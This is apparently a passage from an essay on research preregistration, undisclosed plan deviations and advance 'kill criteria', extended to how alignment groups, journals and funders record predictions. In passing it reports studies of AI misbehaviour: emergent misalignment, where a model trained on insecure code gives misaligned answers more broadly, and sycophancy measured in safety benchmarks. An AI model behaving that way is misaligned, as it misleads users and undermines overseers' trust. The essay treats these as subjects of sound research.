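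Undisclosed changes are just as common in psychology. Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies from papers with a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*. In two, the researchers followed their plan completely, and in one they disclosed every departure. In the other 24, they made at least one departure that they did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12).

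Larger samples show similar results. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. Researchers left out a registered hypothesis in 52% of the studies, added one in 57%, and changed the direction of a prediction in 18%. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, also reports frequent undisclosed departures from preregistrations in a separate sample of 300 studies.

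Departures on this scale may help explain why *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by the same group (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues), found no sign that preregistered studies had fewer significant results or smaller effects. The paper matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537. Similarly, Brodeur and colleagues found that preregistration in economics made little difference without a complete analysis plan.

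The remedy is for someone to compare the paper with the record before publication. Giving reviewers the registration may not be enough. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a trial in which medical journals sent reviewers information about each study's registration, with no measurable effect. *Discrepancy review* tests whether it is feasible to assign the comparison to one reviewer. Alignment researchers often publish informally, without reviewers, so the funder or the outside judge would have to make the comparison.

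### A retracted paper about replicability

Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported in November 2023, in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, on 16 new findings that several laboratories had tried to repeat. The laboratories succeeded in 86% of attempts, far more often than in earlier projects of this kind, and the paper credited careful methods, including preregistration. The 17 authors included the director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, and a member of the Data Colada team. The paper stated that the researchers had preregistered every analysis, for the individual studies and for the project as a whole.

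Bak-Coleman and Devezer disagreed. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they argue that the project did not originally set out to measure replicability, and that the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the original paper's title. The project began as a study of whether effects shrink when scientists keep investigating them.

The project's files were public, so anyone could check this. Jessica (2023), in the statistics blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither appeared to describe the main analysis. The 2018 plan covered an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and the 2019 plan covered exploratory work that the paper left out.

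*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors' reasons, given in *Retraction Note* (2024), include the missing preregistration, the choice of outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data", and incomplete reporting. All the authors accepted the retraction because their statements about preregistering the overall project were incorrect, but they disagreed with the editors' other concerns. The journal invited them to submit a new manuscript.

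In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. The paper claimed that its pilot studies were also preregistered, but she found preregistrations for only a handful of them. She also notes that two of the original reviewers had complained about missing details on the pilots before publication. Some readers thought the treatment was harsh. One pointed out that many published papers have similar faults and nobody retracts them, and another was uncomfortable that the journal had known about many of the problems when it accepted the paper.

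The case shows that people can put a lot of trust in a claim of preregistration without opening the files. It doesn't show that careful methods fail to improve replicability, or that anyone meant to deceive. A funder should ask for the exact passage in the record that predicted the main result, because a link to an archive is very weak evidence that the prediction was made.

### Judging one's own record

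A team that scores its own record can cheat without changing the record. If the detector leads by 9.6 points, the team can round up to 10. If it succeeds on only one of the two kinds of test model, the team can call that a partial success. Casper faced this kind of decision when he judged his own predictions about Anthropic's paper.

A biased judge tends to resolve every doubtful case in the same direction. If a record contains eight doubtful cases and each is equally likely to go either way, the chance that all eight favour the team is 1 in 256. Someone from another group can decide these cases in an hour or two. Two teams could judge each other's records for free, as long as they aren't so friendly that they judge each other leniently.

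The team should still have a chance to reply. Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the researchers concerned and changed 14 of the 162 because of the replies. Eleven of those changes were in the researchers' favour.

### Drift and dishonesty

Most departures from a plan probably involve no intention to deceive. One team that Claesen and colleagues studied had planned to test 80 children and accidentally recruited 81, which it disclosed. Others had changed an analysis because a reviewer asked them to, made typing errors in the plan, or left a step out of the plan, such as removing duplicate internet addresses, because they thought everyone did it. Only 15 of the 92 EEG papers followed their plans completely, which Clayson blames on lack of time, not fraud.

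If researchers were mainly switching to hypotheses that gave significant results, the hypotheses they added or changed should be significant more often than the rest. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* did not find sufficient evidence of this pattern. The evidence from medicine is more worrying. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite includes eight studies of whether switching affected significance, and switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see every outcome the researchers had measured.

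Even a pattern of convenient changes doesn't prove dishonesty, since honest teams also check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. A judge can usually avoid the question of motive by scoring the project against the original record first, then against the amended one, and reporting both verdicts. The team has to justify the changes only if the two verdicts differ.

Motive matters more when a funder decides whether to support the team again. A team that forgot to log its changes may only need a reminder, but a team that registered a plan after seeing the results will probably find a way around any new rule. It isn't clear that people improve with practice. Heirene and colleagues found that gambling researchers wrote more specific plans and followed them more closely between 2017 and 2020, but van den Akker and colleagues found no change over time in the 300 psychology studies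 they examined.

### Which safeguards are worth their cost

The table applies these safeguards to the hypothetical detector project. Its effort estimates are rough guesses, except for the time needed to check a paper, which comes from COMPare.

| Safeguard | Cost | Worth it for this project? |
|---|---|---|
| Email the record to an outside judge | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Divide 100 points among causes of failure | 30 minutes | Yes |
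| Log every experiment automatically | Half a day | Yes, because it also helps the team |
| Try the wording on two outsiders | 3 hours | Yes |
| Compare the final paper with the record | 1 to 7 hours | Yes, at least for the main result |
| Have the judge keep the data and run the tests | 3 days, or about $3,000 | Yes, because the March test decides how half the budget is spent |
| Plan every analysis in detail | A week | No, except for the March and June tests |
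| Have another group repeat the project | Up to $180,000 | No, unless a company plans to rely on the detector |

Of the safeguards the project should pay for, the outside judge is the most expensive. Stopping in March saves about $90,000, so a judge who costs $3,000 is worth hiring if they prevent that waste in at least one project in thirty.

Very detailed plans are harder to justify. Van den Akker and colleagues found that researchers who used longer templates usually wrote more complete plans. But Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, objects that the ratings were subjective and that the comparison of short and long templates had a hidden flaw. According to Data Colada, the group's own preregistration ran to 6,247 words. That length may suit a study of 300 papers with dozens of coders, but a small team doing exploratory work would have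 to rewrite most of the plan after the first surprising result.

Yamada's strongest remedy is for journals to hire independent laboratories to repeat registered studies. Klonsky also considers replication the only real test of whether a finding will hold up. A cheaper version for a small project is to publish its code and trained detector, so that anyone who wants to use the detector can test it on new examples first. Such tests would reveal an exaggerated result, but not whether the team had been right to start the project.

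## How often alignment groups keep such records

Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment projects write down kill criteria or expectations in advance, so any percentage would be a guess. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but that is an impression from reading the literature. It also covers only one part of alignment research and one kind of record.

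Outsiders can look for public records, such as registered plans and dated forum posts, but they can't count private ones, so a lack of public records doesn't show that a team keeps none. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, has described its two-week limits but hasn't published what its researchers write down for each project.

Public records include the predictions about the maze-solving network, Casper's forecasts and the thresholds a researcher saved in a code repository in 2026. The developmental interpretability agenda listed ways it might fail, though without numbers. These examples don't show how often alignment groups keep such records, because people discuss the teams that publish predictions and nobody keeps a list of the teams that don't.

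### Preregistration in machine learning

There is slightly better evidence on AI research as a whole. In a 2021 column for *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen reported checking the websites of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports. The Center for Open Science listed more than 250 journals that did, but none specialised in AI. Gundersen also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, which publishes registered reports in many fields, and found none about AI.

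Gundersen considered whether registered reports are unsuited to AI research, but could not make a case against them in journals. The format is no use for theory or exploratory work, but a survey he co-wrote had found that 81% of papers at the top AI conferences were experimental. An extra round of review also slows researchers down when being first matters, and AI researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, which review each paper once.

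His search is weak evidence about alignment groups today, because it is several years old and covered registered reports, the most demanding kind of advance record. A team could write a one-page record for every project without involving a journal.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, where researchers submitted plans for review before they had results. These submissions were close to registered reports, but a search of journals would have missed them. The workshops don't seem to have led to a permanent track. In 2026, Vaccaro still recommended that conferences consider a separate track for preregistered studies, at least for experiments with AI agents. She also wanted conferences to ask authors whether they had preregistered and, if not, why. The answers would make much of the counting easy.

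Some machine learning researchers may also misunderstand what preregistration is for. Hofman and colleagues interviewed the six doctoral students who had tried their form, and all but one saw clear value in it. Asked what they would do if a model scored worse than expected on the test data, three students described changes that would involve reusing that data. Two thought they could keep updating the preregistration as they went. Anyone counting these records therefore has to read what each one says, because a team may sincerely call a plan a "preregistration" after revising it in light of the results.

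### Preregistered safety studies

A few safety researchers do preregister. Gringras, for example, preregistered a study of how scaffolds affect model safety. A scaffold is software that adds reasoning steps, splits up a task or combines several answers. Companies often run models inside scaffolds, but safety tests usually question the model directly. Gringras tested six leading models both directly and through three scaffolds, with questions about bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and scored 60,112 answers. His registered plan treated a scaffold as making no practical difference if it changed the average safety score by less than 2 percentage points.

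Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average by 0.8 points, which was within that margin. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Map-reduce divides a question among several calls to the model, and it usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the model was often answering a different kind of question. In a later experiment, changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. The effects also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

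The margin was useful because the two 0.8-point drops were statistically significant. A researcher who wanted a more dramatic paper could have reported that all three scaffolds make models less safe. Gringras had committed to a 2-point margin in advance, so could not easily do that.

The questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual recall, so he added a different sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the plan and kept the original questions as a control. A judge would want to compare the dates of the addendum and the first results. He labelled the later experiment on question formats exploratory because the main results had prompted it, even though he fixed its design before running it.

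At least one reported figure changed despite the registration. An earlier summary on Gringras's project page gave the reliability of model safety rankings as 0.00, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and called composite safety scores unreliable. The October 2026 version of the paper reports 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, and says only that the evidence doesn't support relying on a single composite score.

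*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether language models leave out clinical information, departed further from its plan. The researchers had planned a structured evaluation of every response in the main phase and had promised to exclude pilot data from that phase's analysis. They evaluated only 245 of the 3,600 main responses this way, or about 7%, and used pilot data as well. They had also registered that they would revise the evaluation's instructions if its agreement with physicians fell below a kappa of 0.60 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they never ran that check. They disclosed all this in a table comparing each registered test with what they did.

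*Alignment Backfire* (2026), on how safety measures affect groups of AI agents in 16 languages, can't simply be classified as preregistered or not, because its four studies differ. The researchers did not register the first, registered the second between its exploratory and confirmatory stages, and registered the third before collecting data. They also registered the fourth, but updated the plan twice when they had to substitute models.

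Preregistration greatly changed how readers could interpret a well-known result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly more generally. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on the 48 questions they had preregistered. Both figures support the basic finding, but a reader who saw only the first would think the behaviour was about three times as common.

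All of these registrations concern how to test a hypothesis, so even a complete count of registered safety studies would provide almost no information about abandonment thresholds.

### The field's own lists and plans

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is close to a census of public work in the field. It draws on a year of alignment papers, Alignment Forum posts and Twitter, and organises about 800 links by research agenda. Entries typically give an agenda's theory of change (how the work is supposed to reduce risk), critiques, funders, a rough estimate of staff and recent outputs. They have no standard field for success conditions, predicted results or stopping conditions.

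This doesn't show that the agendas lack them, since the compilers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry and may not have looked. But a donor can't learn from the review what would make a group give up. The review lists no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, so in 2025 an outsider had no official plan to compare with the company's results.

The new Alignment Journal may make failed research ideas easier to find. It began inviting submissions in 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. It is seeking more negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that "failed for an articulable reason". It also plans to pay reviewers and have one of them write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. It has not announced plans to offer registered reports.

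That omission fits the journal's focus on theory, since readers can check a proof whether or not its author expected the theorem to be true. However, the journal will reject benchmark papers, as well as interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Researchers doing these kinds of work have many results to choose from, so an advance record would be especially useful.

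*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* (2026) describes another group, which plans to rebuild influential safety experiments from scratch and see whether the results hold. The plan warns that if replications keep confirming what the replicators already believed, this probably reflects the replicators more than the papers. It also predicts that most replications will work, with at most two very minor problems. The team could easily turn this into a proper forecast by writing down a probability for each paper before starting, but the plan doesn't mention doing so.

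Second Look Research ran a summer fellowship for replications of this kind. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group proposes to repeat selected experiments whenever a company releases a new model, usually for $5,000 or less per paper, and to post the results even when they are unsurprising. That would leave fewer null results unpublished. But a replication only tests whether a finding holds, and can't show what the original researchers expected or when they would have stopped.

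### Scher's proposal for a registry

Aaron Scher considered a more direct remedy around 2023, during a training programme for alignment researchers. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* describes a registry linked to a journal that would publish experiments whatever their results. Researchers could avoid repeating one another's failures, and automated researchers might one day learn from thousands of small negative results. But Scher concluded that the registry didn't seem like a very good idea, because of its costs and because it would probably fail.

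Writing up a negative result takes time, and researchers get little credit for it if their colleagues don't respect the venue. Reviewers' time might also be better spent elsewhere. These are good objections to the journal, but they apply much less to the registry. The Alignment Journal considers about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers, and at that price, reviewing 100 projects a year would cost about $300,000. A registry that only stores dated records needs no reviewers. One precedent is PROSPERO, where researchers register their plans for reviews of existing studies. Vaccaro describes it as widely endorsed.

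Scher also wanted a minimum standard of competence, because a team's failure is almost no evidence against a technique if the team did its experiments badly. Such a standard matters more to somebody deciding whether to try the same technique than to a funder judging the team, since poor work is one of the things the funder is trying to detect. A registered plan would also help outsiders assess competence by showing them which baseline and test the team had chosen.

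Some experiments are dangerous to publicise. If the registry left them out, a novice might learn from the gaps where to look, although Scher noted that the same objection would apply to any clear map of the field. He also worried that researchers might feel obliged to publish a dangerous result, or might reveal by staying silent that they had found one. A registry could reduce this problem by letting any team seal its record for any reason. Outsiders could then infer little from a team's silence, but only if teams with harmless projects also used the option.

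The hardest problem is getting people to take part. A registry is a poor guide to a field if few researchers use it, and nobody gains much by joining first. In medicine, much of the participation came from laws and journals' rules. Vaccaro suggests that funders consider making preregistration a condition of grants for experiments with AI agents, and a large alignment funder could do the same. It couldn't impose that condition on projects that AI companies pay for themselves, and Scher expected some of that work to stay private.

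He preferred two cheaper measures: respected researchers could advocate publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants to write them up. Both would make more failures public, but neither would produce a document written before the result. A plain archive of dated records would be more useful for judging whether a failed bet was sound, and it need not cost much more.

### What funders write down

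At least one large philanthropic funder has also scored its own predictions. Staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, can add predictions to their internal write-up when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. By 16 March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, on subjects from hens' welfare to COVID-19 vaccines. Staff had scored 743 of the 1,345 that had come due. Many of the other 602 were unscored because staff would not review them until the grant came up for renewal.

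The 743 scored predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Resolution improved the score by 0.037, while miscalibration worsened it by only about 0.004, so the staff's probabilities were roughly right on average but did little to separate successes from failures. Open Philanthropy suggested this was because staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

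Staff were also somewhat overconfident. Events they rated above 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such events. After a reader pointed out that several other groups of forecasts leaned toward overconfidence, the post's author ran another test and found stronger evidence of overconfidence overall.

The person who made a prediction usually scored it, because they were also the main contact with the grantee. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that staff might have picked easy questions or resolved unclear cases in their own favour. If the 602 unscored predictions had an average score of 0.29, all 1,345 together would have been no better than saying 50% every time. They may have been much better than that, but outsiders can't check.

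Open Philanthropy published totals, a calibration curve and a few examples, but kept the individual predictions in its database. The figures do not separate AI safety from other areas, so they can't show how well the funder predicts alignment research. They also record the funder's expectations, which may have been quite different from a grantee's.

FutureSearch's 2026 project *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* published forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July. The company's AI forecaster estimated each proposal's chance of achieving a stated outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. Timaeus's chance of having two unaffiliated groups use or extend its methods was 46% if the donor gave nothing and 49% if the donor gave the full amount. For the campaign group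 ControlAI, the chance of getting 250 parliamentarians outside the US to support its statements rose from 39% to 70%.

Anyone will be able to score these forecasts in 2029, but the test will be weak. The probabilities add up to about 6 successes if the donor funds nobody and about 8.5 if the donor fills every request, so a total of 7 or 8 would fit either. Each proposal will also receive only one level of funding, so at most 18 of the 54 forecasts can be checked against outcomes. The forecaster did not contact the applicants, and a general-purpose AI agent sometimes disagreed with it. For example, the forecaster gave one policy group an 11% chance of success with no donation, while the agent gave it 28%. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, FutureSearch's forum version of the same work, discloses that its writer works for the company, which makes the forecasting tool.

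The outcomes all measure uptake, which FutureSearch chose because impact is hard to measure. But uptake is an unreliable measure of whether research has succeeded. Many groups adopted sparse autoencoders before anyone had shown that they could beat linear probes, so they would have counted as a success under a question of this kind.

The applicants' own expectations would be more useful, and some are public. Manifund, a website where people post funding proposals, has asked applicants what would most likely cause their project to fail and what the outcome would be if it did. The answers are dated and usually written before the work starts, so a proposal that also includes a checkable goal is a simple advance record. But applicants don't have to give a probability or a point at which they would stop. Many other funders keep completed applications private, so outsiders can see only the blank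 forms.

### How to do a proper count

A count should sample projects, not papers, because a search of papers misses projects that teams abandoned without publishing. Suppose 100 projects have abandonment thresholds and 100 don't. If half of the first group stop early and publish nothing, and all the others publish, a search of papers will find thresholds in 50 of 150 projects, or 33%, when the true share is 50%.

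Researchers could list every project that began in a set period, such as the first half of 2027, using funders' published grants, public proposals, fellowship programmes and the groups named in Arb Research's review. They could then remove duplicates and draw a random sample. A sample of 200 would give a rough answer. If 10 projects had public records, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. If none did, the true share would probably be below 1.5%.

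Researchers counting these records should search public sources before contacting anyone, because a team that hears about the count may write a record in response. They should search again two years later to see what happened to each project and whether the team changed its plan. Coding each part of a record separately would avoid counting a plan for a statistical test as a kill criterion.

| Item | Possible codes |
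|---|---|
| Success condition | None; vague; specific enough for two coders to agree which invented results would meet it |
| Predicted result | None; in words only; with a probability |
| Abandonment threshold | None; a date only; a result only; both |
| Reasons for choosing the project | None; reasons given; reasons and rejected alternatives given |
| Evidence for the date | The team's word; a file history the team controls; an outside archive or recipient |
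| Amendments, after two years | None; disclosed; undisclosed |
| What the team did, after two years | Never reached its threshold; reached it and stopped; reached it and continued |

Two people should code each record independently, without knowing the project's result. For a paper like *Alignment Backfire*, they should code each study separately. If they work at the speed of Arb Research's compilers, about two hours per entry, the first round will take 800 hours, or roughly five months of one person's time.

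The public search would miss private records, so the researchers could then ask each team to show any it has to an auditor, who would promise to publish only the codes. The auditor should ask for evidence of each record's date that someone outside the team can confirm, such as an email to a funder. An AI company should give the auditor a full list of the projects it began in the period and let the auditor choose which to inspect.

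Some teams will refuse or not reply, and the results should show how many. Suppose that of 200 teams, 10 have public records, 30 show private ones to the auditor, 20 claim to have records but won't show them, 60 say they have none and 80 never answer. Then between 20% and 70% of the teams have records. Leaving out the 100 uncertain teams would give a figure of 40%, but that would probably be too high, since teams with good records have more reason to reply. The researchers could narrow the range by following up with a random 20 of the 80 silent teams until nearly all had answered, which would help more than adding 200 more teams to the sample.
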